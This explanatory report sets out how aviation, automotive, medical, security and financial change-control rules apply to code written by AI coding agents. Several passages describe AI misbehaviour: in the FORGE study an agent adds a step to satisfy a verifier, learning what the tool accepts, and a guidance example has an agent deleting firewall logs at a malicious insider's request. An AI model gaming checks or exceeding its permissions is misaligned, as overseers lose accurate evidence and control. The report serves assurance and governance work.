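Under all four standards, engineers start from the product rather than the code, asking, for example, what happens if the sensor reads 20 degrees too low. The answer sets the level, which determines how much evidence the software needs. In cars, the level also determines how independent the assurance work has to be, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). Engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid harm.

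The editions of the aviation, car and industrial standards in the table all predate coding agents and have no separate rules for them, so an agent's code has to meet the same requirements as an engineer's.

### What DO-178C asks for at each level

*AMC 20-115D* (2017), from Europe's aviation safety agency (EASA), sets out how companies can use the DO-178C standard and accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to comply with the law. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took the same position that year. A company that chooses DO-178C has to satisfy every objective for its software's level, such as showing that the source code meets the requirements.

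| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 or 33 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries among the occupants | 69 | 18 or 21 |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, perhaps minor injuries | 62 | 5 or 8 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience, such as a changed flight plan | 26 | 2, by the lower count |
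| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Independence means that the person who verifies an item did not write it. Published counts of the objectives that require independence (the last column) differ. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools for aircraft software, gives the higher figures. By either count, moving from level C to level A adds only nine objectives, but the number that require independence rises by 25. Much of level A's extra strictness therefore comes from having someone else do the checking.

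The tests also become more demanding from level C to level A. Suppose a heater may start only if `(cold && door_closed)`. At level C, the tests must run every statement, which one test with both conditions true can do. Level B also requires a test in which the heater stays off, such as one with a warm cabinet. At level A, the tests must show that each condition changes the outcome by itself, so they must also include a cold cabinet with an open door. At every level, the tests must come from the requirements, so an agent that writes tests from the code just to reach the coverage target has not met the objective.

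Testing the finished product could not replace all this evidence. Rapita Systems gives a failure rate of at most one in a billion for level A, and engineers measure that rate per flight hour. Demonstrating it at 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

To get approval, the company submits its plan, a list of the exact software versions and a summary of what it did. If it later changes the software, it analyzes which parts the change affects and which checks it has to repeat. Software that crews can load into installed equipment needs protection against corruption and partial loading. The equipment must let people verify the part number after loading and prevent anyone from accidentally switching on the loading function during cruise.

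EASA lets companies keep using processes built for the older DO-178B on new projects only if they meet certain conditions, one of which is that their development environment has not changed significantly. A company that gives its programmers a coding agent would struggle to argue that it meets this condition.

### Independence and release in the other fields

IEC 61508 requires an independent safety assessment. At SIL 1, an independent person can carry it out, while SIL 4 requires an independent organization. Under ISO 26262, the assessors of an ASIL D product must be independent of the development team in management, resources and authority to release. Before production starts, a named person signs a release for one version and configuration.

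In IEC 62304, the software's safety class affects how much evidence is required more than how independent the checker must be. Class A software needs requirements and system tests. Class B adds an architecture, checks of individual units and integration tests, and class C adds a detailed design. Before release, the manufacturer has to finish verification, list the known defects that remain, record the version and archive it. For classes B and C, the manufacturer also has to evaluate those defects and record how it built the software.

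In the United States, 2023 guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets two levels of documentation for submissions. The fuller level applies if a software fault could plausibly kill or seriously injure someone, assuming no protective measures. It adds the design specification and detailed results from unit and integration tests. The manufacturer may also need new clearance before releasing a change, even a single line, that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

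FDA guidance from September 2025 ties the testing of software that manufacturers use in production and in their quality systems to the harm its failure could cause. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard under which manufacturers validate quality-system software before first use and, as appropriate, after changes to it. An agent whose verdicts go into the manufacturer's quality records would probably count as such software. The manufacturer would then have to decide whether to revalidate the agent each time its underlying model changed.

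### When a tool needs qualification

Tool qualification is formal evidence that a team can trust a development tool enough to leave its output unchecked. Under DO-178C, a team has to qualify a tool if two things are true:

- The tool eliminates, reduces or automates an activity that the standard requires.
- Nobody verifies the tool's output in the way the standard requires.

A companion document, DO-330, describes how to qualify a tool. It has five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. The level depends on the software and on what the tool could do wrong:

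| Unverified use of the tool | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It could miss an error, and its result also justifies dropping another activity | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Qualifying a tool at TQL-1 takes about as much rigor as developing level A software. A team that wanted to fly an agent's code without verifying it would therefore have to produce evidence of that rigor for the agent itself. If the team verifies the code as it would an engineer's, it doesn't have to qualify the agent.

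EASA (2026) gives the clearest regulator statement on how this applies to AI, in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities: "Tools whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If an organization relies on an AI tool's output in safety-related work without such verification, EASA wants it to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper presents EASA's position and is not a rule. It applies the existing approach to tool qualification to AI without adding an exemption or a ban.

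IEC 61508 similarly sorts tools into three classes. A tool that cannot affect the program, such as a text editor, is T1. A tool that could fail to reveal a defect is T2, and a tool whose output feeds into the program is T3. An agent that writes code would be T3, like a compiler.

### One agent, two confidence levels

ISO 26262 asks two questions about each use of a tool. The first is whether a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. The second is how likely the team is to prevent or catch the malfunction. The answers give a tool confidence level (TCL):

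| Could the tool introduce or miss an error? | Confidence that the team would prevent or catch it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | – | TCL1 |
| Yes | High | TCL1 |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 |
| Yes | Low | TCL3 |

A tool classified as TCL1 needs no qualification. Suppose the temperature firmware monitors a car's battery pack, and the team has rated a failure to detect overheating as ASIL C.

**The agent writes code, and the team verifies all of it.** The agent could introduce an error, for example by misreading the sensor's scale. An engineer who did not prompt the agent checks every change against the requirements, and another engineer's tests run on the real hardware. If the team can justify high confidence that these checks would catch the agent's errors, the result is TCL1.

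When the agent writes the tests and the team trusts them, the agent cannot put an error into the product, but it can miss one, for instance by never testing a disconnected sensor. Nobody reads the tests and no later step checks for the same errors, so confidence in catching the omission is low and the agent is rated TCL3. The team then has to qualify the agent for this use. At ASIL C, the standard highly recommends either validating the tool against its requirements or using one developed under a safety standard.

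The same model receives both ratings because, under the standard, the rating depends on how the team uses the tool. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, the first case would also lose its good rating unless somebody checked the tests.

ISO 26262 sets no percentage for "high" confidence. A team would struggle to defend that rating after planting defects and finding that its checks miss 15% of them. It could claim the rating more easily if it had never measured the miss rate, so an assessor should ask for the measurement.

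### Why an agent is hard to qualify

To qualify a tool, a team writes down what the tool should do, tests it against that description and freezes the version. Compilers and coverage tools suit this process because each does one job on inputs that follow a defined grammar. A coding agent accepts any request in ordinary language, and nobody has a complete description of the right output for each request.

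An agent can also produce different output for identical requests, though this is an easier problem than the missing description of correct behavior. DO-178B stated that only deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input, could qualify. A company can reduce the variation by running a fixed copy of a model with its randomness turned off. But a slightly reworded request may still produce different code, and code that comes out the same every time can still be wrong.

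The agent can also change after a team has tested it. Its behavior depends on its model, instructions and tools, and a vendor can update any of them without the team knowing.

Incomplete engineering records can make the inconsistency worse. In *AI as Consumer and Participant*, Ji (2026) gave a language model a sample requirement that a vehicle stop from 100 km/h within 10 meters on a poor road. The model correctly calculated that this would take a deceleration of about 3.9 g, more than tires can deliver on any surface. But the record didn't include the source of the 10-meter figure, so the model filled the gaps from its training. Ji argues that another tool or prompt could produce a different answer, and that nobody could tell from the record which was right. The paper tested only one model, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that somebody has to check the requirements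 too.

In practice, agents may write the code, while qualified tools and independent people verify it. An agent can also review the code, and someone investigates any fault it reports. If it finds none, the team doesn't count that as evidence that the code is correct and still carries out every required check. Agents can help write a conventional checking program, which the team then qualifies and freezes like any other tool.

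### What regulators are revising

Much of the new guidance on AI in these fields concerns models that run inside the product, such as one that recognizes a runway. EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025, then consulted until August 12 on a paper extending its guidance to more advanced automation (EASA, 2026). Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* describes AI that helps to build a product as a separate strand of EASA's work for 2024–2027. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone website, reports that the 2025 proposal excludes AI verification tools that have no independent human check.

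The FAA is also working within existing safety requirements. One principle in its AI roadmap is to treat AI as a tool rather than a human and to assign responsibility clearly. By that principle, a second agent can't serve as the independent person who verifies the first agent's code, because it is another tool that the team has to check or qualify.

More specific rules for tools may follow. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists ISO 22440, a draft international standard with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also lists ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard planned for the end of 2026.

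ISO 26262 is under revision. A 12-week vote on the draft of Part 8, which covers confidence in software tools, began on October 14, 2026, according to *ISO/DIS 26262-8*, a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL Solutions did not expect the third edition until 2027. Existing products may stay under the old rules for years, because ISO's *WD 26262-7.2*, a draft of the part on production, exempts systems already released or under development when the new edition comes out.

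### Generated code that outscored the engineers

Aircraft and car makers also follow coding standards, which restrict how programmers may use a language. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) notes that DO-178C requires a company to define and follow such a standard. MISRA is a common choice for C and C++. The models tested in that study, which are now outdated, produced no MISRA-compliant C++ by default.

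In October 2026, researchers from Amazon Web Services and the car-parts maker AUMOVIO published a comparison that seemed to favor the models. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, took 822 functions from production car software and had models write them again from the requirements, documentation and interfaces. They scored both versions with automatic checkers that search the text for patterns inspired by MISRA and another car industry standard. The table shows the average number of violations per function for the engineers' code and for three of the five model setups:

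| Who wrote the code | C, coding | C, architecture | C++, coding | C++, architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained further on AUMOVIO's code | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |

In C, every model setup scored higher than the engineers, whose code was already in vehicles, but Zinovyeva and colleagues examined the code and concluded that the score was misleading. A pointer holds the memory address of some data, and using an empty one can crash a program. The models' code tested for empty pointers almost everywhere, which raised their scores. The engineers often left the test out because another part of the program already guaranteed a valid pointer. The checkers examined one function at a time, so they counted each omission as a violation. The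 extra tests also take up memory and make the program's timing harder to analyze.

The models had another advantage because their prompts included the same rules the checkers used for scoring. The engineers wrote their code before the assistant existed. In C++, where the rules depend more on the company's own conventions, the engineers had the fewest coding violations.

The explanation for the C result is convincing, but the researchers did not test it, for example by rescoring the code with a checker that can follow a pointer across functions. They also didn't compile the generated code or run tests on it, so the scores can't show whether either version works or which is safer. A gate that accepted whichever code had fewer violations would have accepted the models' C without evidence that it met any requirement.

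Nine AUMOVIO developers then used the assistant for two weeks on their own projects. It has one tool for writing code, one for editing it and one for checking it against the rules, which developers can run whenever they like. The paper calls the checking tool the most used, but it got only four survey votes to three for each of the others. Developers also ran it on human-written code. Only one of the nine said the generated code always followed the rules, and five said it did most of the time.

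The researchers recommend keeping the checker independent of the generator and having qualified engineers review everything the assistant produces, to avoid shared blind spots. Having the developer start the check prevents the agent from skipping it, but the check's effectiveness still depends on the quality of its rules.

### FORGE: formal verification in a loop

Proof offers a stronger check than searching for patterns. DO-178C has a supplement on formal methods, which include machine-checked proof. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE to produce such evidence for code written by an agent:

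1. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, writes a control program in a restricted form of Java.
2. Ordinary software extracts a state machine from the code. This is a model of the program's operating modes and the conditions for moving between them.
3. Three verifiers check different properties. Dafny checks what must hold before and after each step, FDR4 looks for modes in which the program gets stuck or loops forever, and Isabelle proves properties of the model as a whole.
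4. Another check rejects any result that passed only because there was nothing to prove.
5. FORGE turns each failure into a correction for the agent, which edits the code and tries again.

The researchers tried it on a small ground robot, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle, and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. The projects had between 23 and 81 requirements. All 15 runs passed every check within two or three rounds. When the agent had only one attempt and no feedback, none of the 30 runs passed.

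The second result is weaker evidence for the verifiers than it appears, because 11 of the 30 programs did not compile and another ten all contained the same clash with a reserved word. Better evidence comes from a separate experiment in which the agent got feedback from the compiler and the extraction steps but not from the verifiers. All 15 programs still failed at least one verifier.

A change can also satisfy a verifier without removing a hazard. Isabelle rejected the leak-finding robot because no operation covered its final mode, in which it did nothing. Following FORGE's feedback, the agent added an idle step, which satisfied the proof, although Wei and colleagues describe the original behavior as harmless. As with AUMOVIO's checkers, the agent had learned what the tool would accept. Unlike those checkers, FORGE's verifiers also enforce properties that matter, such as never getting stuck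 while the robot is moving.

Wei and colleagues describe the output as evidence toward certification. A company would still have to qualify the tools, validate the requirements and have independent reviewers examine the case. The main gap is that nobody has proved that the state machine extracted from the Java code means the same as the code. If it doesn't, all three verifiers could approve a program that differs from the one the company ships. The trials also covered only one model and one type of control program, and much firmware is written in C, not Java.

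FORGE's design shows how tool qualification can shape a project. The team could have had the agent write the state machine and used an existing tool to turn it into C, but they would then have had to qualify that tool because its output would be the shipped code. In FORGE, the shipped code is Java that an engineer can read, and the tools only supply evidence about it. If a company wanted that evidence to replace required tests, it would have to qualify the verifiers too.

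### Too strict or too lax?

One complaint is that these rules cancel out much of the benefit of using an agent. Verification already takes up a large part of a safety-critical project, so writing the code faster saves little time overall. Human programmers also don't produce the same code every time, and they don't have to go through the qualification that tools do.

The comparison with programmers supports the rules, because the standards require checks on code whether a programmer or an agent writes it. Qualification becomes an issue only when the agent replaces a check. A company that considers the checks excessive can propose another method to EASA, but it bears the heavy burden of showing an equivalent level of safety. In 2021, a task force co-chaired by EASA and FAA produced criteria for accepting alternatives to DO-178C.

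Others could reasonably find the rules too lax, because they rely on verification to catch an agent's mistakes, using methods designed for human mistakes. Software can count as "fully verified" even if a tired reviewer checked it. The argument that following DO-178C makes software safe is mostly implicit in the document, and NASA ran a project to write it out so that people could examine it.

This second concern seems more serious, especially as the volume of code grows. The standards specify which checks each change needs, but they don't limit how many changes one reviewer may approve in a day. Reviewers can therefore sign every change without having time to read it properly. A company can prevent this by limiting how much code the agent may submit to what its reviewers can handle.

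## What security law and change-control rules require

Security law covers many more products than safety standards do, including the household temperature sensor. Banks, card processors and government agencies also have their own rules about who may change software. Most of these rules assume that people write and review code, so companies have to work out whether the wording also fits a model.

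### Which products the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning devices and software that connect to another device or a network. It applies to any company that sells such products in the EU. Cars, medical devices and certified aircraft equipment have separate rules, and the Act doesn't cover open-source software that its makers don't monetize.

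The Act also covers a remote service if the manufacturer is responsible for its design and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The temperature sensor's firmware and a phone app that customers install are covered, and so is the API if one of the device's functions depends on it. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, a web application that customers reach only through a browser is not covered unless it supports a product's functions.

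The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) that build pipelines and systems that distribute updates don't count as remote services of this kind. The company's gates are therefore not part of the regulated product, though the company will have to document how it tests the product and distributes updates securely.

### Reporting duties since September 2026

Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Reports go through one online platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

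If an engineer confirms at 18:00 on Friday, December 4, that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in the sensor's firmware, the early warning is due by 18:00 on Saturday and the notification by 18:00 on Monday. If the company has a fix ready on December 14, the final report is due by December 28. For a severe incident, the final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification.

An incident can count as severe if it could lead to malicious code in a product, even if it hasn't yet. If an agent installs a poisoned package on the build server, the company may have to report the incident even when a later gate stops the release.

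Under the Commission's guidance, the reporting clock starts when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer reasonable certainty. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, notes that the reporting platform opened without a field for when the manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability. Companies therefore need their own record of that moment, especially when an agent reads the production alerts. If the agent identifies an attack at 2:00 and nobody opens its report until 9:00, counting from 9:00 would be risky. It is safer to have the agent alert a person at once and to count from the agent's finding.

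These duties also cover products sold before the rest of the Act applies, and they continue after the manufacturer stops supporting a product. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

### What a manufacturer must document from December 2027

The main requirements apply from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess each product's security risks, ship it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security fixes for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. They must also complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. The manufacturer of an ordinary temperature sensor can do the assessment itself, but some products, such as smart locks and alarm systems, face stricter procedures.

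None of the required documents has to state whether a person or an agent wrote the code. The Act's article on AI concerns products that are themselves high-risk AI systems. But an agent can make some of the records harder to keep accurate:

| What the Act requires | What to watch for with an agent |
|---|---|
| A machine-readable list of components, covering at least the top-level dependencies | An agent may add or replace a package, so the build system should generate the list from the artifact |
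| A record of vulnerabilities the manufacturer becomes aware of | AI reviewers can produce many findings, and someone has to record what happened to each |
| Security fixes separate from new features, where technically feasible | An agent asked for a fix may also change nearby code |
| Reports of the tests that show conformity | The results have to belong to the version on sale |
| A public description of each fixed vulnerability, with the affected products, its severity and the remedy | An agent can draft this, but a person should confirm which versions are affected |

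The manufacturer must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years after the product goes on sale, or for the support period if that is longer. An agent vendor may delete its session logs much sooner, so a company that relies on those logs as evidence should keep its own copies.

For products made in series, the manufacturer must also take account of changes in its development process. Introducing a coding agent seems to be such a change, so the company should at least record how it affects the risk assessment.

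An update that counts as a "substantial modification" makes a product legally new, so the product has to go through conformity assessment again. It also subjects a device sold before December 2027 to the main requirements, which otherwise wouldn't apply. Most updates aren't substantial modifications, but Addleshaw Goddard reports that even a security update can be one if it introduces risks that the original assessment didn't foresee, for example by adding an interface that outsiders can reach.

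Adding the customer API to an existing device could therefore be a substantial modification, while correcting the temperature formula probably would not be. An agent can list the new interfaces, data flows and dependencies in a release, but a named person should decide whether they go beyond the risk assessment. That person should decide at the release gate, because any further assessment has to be done before the update reaches customers.

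The Act also requires "effective and regular tests and reviews" of a product's security. That wording doesn't rule out an AI reviewer, but the manufacturer remains responsible if the reviews aren't effective. As of July 27, 2026, the EU had not yet listed any harmonized standard that would let a company presume its product complies.

### US frameworks and the agencies they bind

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the main frameworks but doesn't enforce them. Other laws, government policies and contracts determine whether a framework is binding.

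The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) lists practices for building software, such as protecting code from unauthorized changes, checking it for vulnerabilities and preserving the records of each release. NIST published version 1.1 in February 2022. It released a draft revision, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), on December 17, 2025, and took comments until January 30. At the end of May 2026, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page still listed 1.1 as the final version.

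The SSDF is voluntary for most companies. Until January 2026, the White House budget office required federal agencies to collect statements from software suppliers that they followed SSDF practices. Agencies can still ask for such a statement in a contract.

*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson) distinguishes code review, in which a person looks at the code, from code analysis, which uses tools to find problems. An organization can choose either or both. By these definitions, an AI reviewer performs code analysis, which can satisfy the practice, but a company that reports this work as "code review" is using the term differently from the framework.

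A 2024 supplement to the SSDF gives guidance on how companies develop generative AI models, not on the code those models write.

SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, has more force. Federal agencies have to use it for their information systems, and contractors that run systems for them usually inherit the duty. These controls bear most directly on an agent's changes:

- **CM-3** requires the organization to review each proposed change, consider its security impact, record the decision and keep the record.
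- **CM-4** requires an analysis of a change's impact before anyone makes it.
- **CM-5** limits who can access a system to change it.
- **AC-5** separates duties, so that one individual doesn't control every step.

CM-3 and AC-5 are in the standard sets for moderate- and high-impact systems, while CM-4 and CM-5 apply to low-impact ones too. CM-3 doesn't require a human reviewer, so an AI review could supply part of the analysis. An optional addition to CM-5 requires dual authorization, which NIST explains as approval by two qualified individuals, so a model can't be one of the two. None of the standard sets includes this addition, but an agency could reasonably choose it for actions such as deleting a database.

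NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. In August 2025, it proposed overlays that adapt SP 800-53 for single-agent and multi-agent AI systems. It also runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI* (2026) lists that initiative among the signs that companies should expect more compliance demands.

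In October 2026, NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten practices for incidents involving rogue agents. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that the practices are voluntary and cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

### Card payments: when the reviewer must be a person

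PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, binds merchants and processors through contracts with card companies and banks. Version 4.0.1, published in June 2024, does not require someone other than the author to review every change, although people often say it does.

Under Requirement 6.2.3, a company must review its custom software for vulnerabilities before release. The notes allow manual review, automated review or both. Requirement 6.2.3.1 applies only to manual review. The reviewers must be people other than the author and must know about secure coding, and management must approve the result before release.

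An AI reviewer can therefore count as the automated review that 6.2.3 allows if it looks for the vulnerabilities the standard covers and the company corrects any it finds. But it can't be one of the "individuals" in 6.2.3.1. If a developer prompts an agent and then reads its code, a cautious company would treat the developer as the author and have a colleague do the manual review, much as GitHub does for Copilot's pull requests.

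The other gates still apply when an organization chooses automated review. Under Requirement 6.5.1, each production change must have a description, a statement of its security impact, approval by authorized parties, test results and a way to return to a secure state. Requirement 6.5.4 separates roles between production and other environments so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. An agent that can write, approve and deploy code would defeat the purpose of that separation, even if it used a different account for each step.

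The PCI Security Standards Council's 2025 guidelines on AI in PCI assessments let assessors use AI as a tool but keep a human assessor responsible for the conclusions. The guidelines cover the assessor's work, not a company's own code review.

### Change controls in financial audits

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies listed in the United States to assess their internal controls over financial reporting each year. Larger companies must also get an outside auditor's opinion on those controls. Code matters here because a faulty change to a billing program can misstate revenue.

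Neither the law nor the main audit standard, AS 2201, specifies who must review a code change. Auditors usually take a list of changes from the production system, select a sample, and ask for the request, test results and approval for each one. They also check whether the person who wrote a change could have deployed it alone. If an agent works through a developer's account that can deploy code, the company may have a control deficiency even if every change was correct.

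An AI approval could be part of such a control, since the standard accepts automated ones, but it would be difficult to prove that it works. Under AS 2201, an auditor can sometimes rely on an earlier test of an automated control if the controls over program changes are still effective and the control itself has not changed. This suits a fixed rule, such as one that blocks payments above a limit, better than an AI reviewer, because any update to the reviewer's model would make the earlier test out of date. The company would need to keep the same model version or test the reviewer again after each update.

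For important financial programs, an independent person's approval is probably still easier to defend to an auditor than a control that relies on a measured miss rate, because AS 2201 sets no acceptable limit for that rate.

### Banks and insurers in the EU

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial businesses since January 17, 2025. Article 9 requires them to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change to their information systems in a controlled way, including changes to firmware and security settings.

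A more detailed regulation, 2024/1774, requires mechanisms that keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and implement them. It also requires a fallback procedure and a later assessment of emergency changes. The emergency path for production releases needs this later assessment.

DORA's independence requirement applies to "functions" rather than "individuals", which leaves more room for an AI reviewer than PCI DSS's rule on manual reviews does. A risk department could run an AI reviewer that developers can't configure and use its result to support an approval. But if the development team chooses the reviewer's model, writes its instructions and can overrule it, the approving function is hardly independent. Management also remains responsible for technology risk, so a person must hold the authority that the AI reviewer exercises.

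### Why the AI Act mostly leaves coding agents alone

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its use. One high-risk group covers listed uses such as hiring, education, law enforcement and the operation of critical infrastructure. The other covers AI that is itself one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one. Writing software is not a listed use, so the high-risk duties usually do not apply to an ordinary coding agent.

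An agent that also scores programmers' performance could fall under the employment category, because that use affects workers. If an agent helps write a high-risk system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, the duties apply to that system, and its provider must meet them no matter who wrote the code.

These duties have not started yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026, moved the start date to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Developers of the agents' underlying models have separate duties, but those don't give a company a procedure for approving an agent's pull request.

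### What voluntary guidance adds

Voluntary guidance deals with agents much more directly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

The guidance gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and can write anywhere on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent becomes a confused deputy and deletes logs that the insider had no permission to delete. The guidance also warns against checking permissions only when an agent starts, because an attacker can then exploit an outdated permission decision.

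The agencies want a person to approve actions when an error would have serious consequences. Their examples include resetting a system and deleting critical records, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* is more permissive about what agents may work on and more specific about gates. It divides controls into those that shape the code while the agent writes it and those that check it in the pipeline. Each control is deterministic, based on a model's judgment, or human. A typical change would go like this:

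1. A person reviews a specification that says what must change and what must stay the same.
2. The agent writes the code under standing security instructions, with its own limited credentials for outside tools.
3. Fixed tools scan for passwords, unsafe code, vulnerable packages and insecure settings. A critical finding stops the build.
4. A separate AI reviewer, preferably a different model, compares the change with the specification.
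5. A person approves the change after the scans, and someone gives a final approval after integration testing and before production.

AWS wants a person to approve most pull requests but says lower-risk ones might qualify for automatic approval as tools improve. Elsewhere it says the merge decision stays with a human. It is also inconsistent about high-severity findings. The control blocks all of them, but the explanation lets them through with a justification. A team that adopts the framework has to settle both points in its own policy.

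AWS reports no miss rates or false-block rates for the framework, and it sells several of the tools it uses as examples. The controls it lists don't require a digest that ties each approval to the deployed artifact, so a team could follow every step and still deploy commit B using the approval for commit A unless its tools prevented that.

The agencies' restriction of agents to low-risk tasks is sensible for agents that act directly on production, but it seems too broad for agents that only propose code, because a proposal has no effect until it passes the later gates. AWS's approach suits these agents better, as long as the gates have been tested and the agents can't bypass them.

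Other voluntary guidance addresses narrower audiences. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* covers risks specific to coding agents, including those that arise when developers let them run with automatic approval. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026), issued on October 26, is for people who use or oversee vibe coding, in which someone describes a program and lets AI write it. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes guidance led by CISA and the NSA, mainly for AI developers, on sandboxes for testing advanced models.

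### The rules compared

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Step it governs | Evidence it asks for | Mentions AI agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Binding on manufacturers since September 11, 2026 | Response after release | Warning within 24 hours, notification within 72, final report | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | Binding from December 11, 2027 | Design, release and updates | Risk assessment, component list, test reports, declaration | No; one article covers high-risk AI products |
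| SSDF 1.1 | Voluntary unless a contract requires it; version 1.2 published as a draft | Development and release | Records of secure practices, code checks and releases | No |
| SP 800-53 | Binding on US federal agencies, and on many contractors | Access and change approval | Impact analysis, decisions, change records | Not in the controls above; NIST has proposed overlays for agents |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Binding by contract | Code review and production changes | Review results, approval, tests, fallback procedure | No |
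| Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 and AS 2201 | Binding on US-listed companies and their auditors | Changes that affect financial reports | Proof that controls work, usually including sampled approvals and tests | No |
| DORA | Binding on EU financial businesses since January 17, 2025 | All system changes | Tests, independent approval, verification, fallback procedure | Not in its change rules |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Start December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system | Rarely applies to a coding agent's work | Risk management, technical documentation, logs, human oversight | Covers AI systems generally |
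| Six-agency guidance | Voluntary | Access, approval and monitoring | Limited permissions, human approval of costly actions | Yes |
| AWS framework | Voluntary | Writing, review and deployment | Specification, scan results, AI review, human approval | Yes, coding agents specifically |
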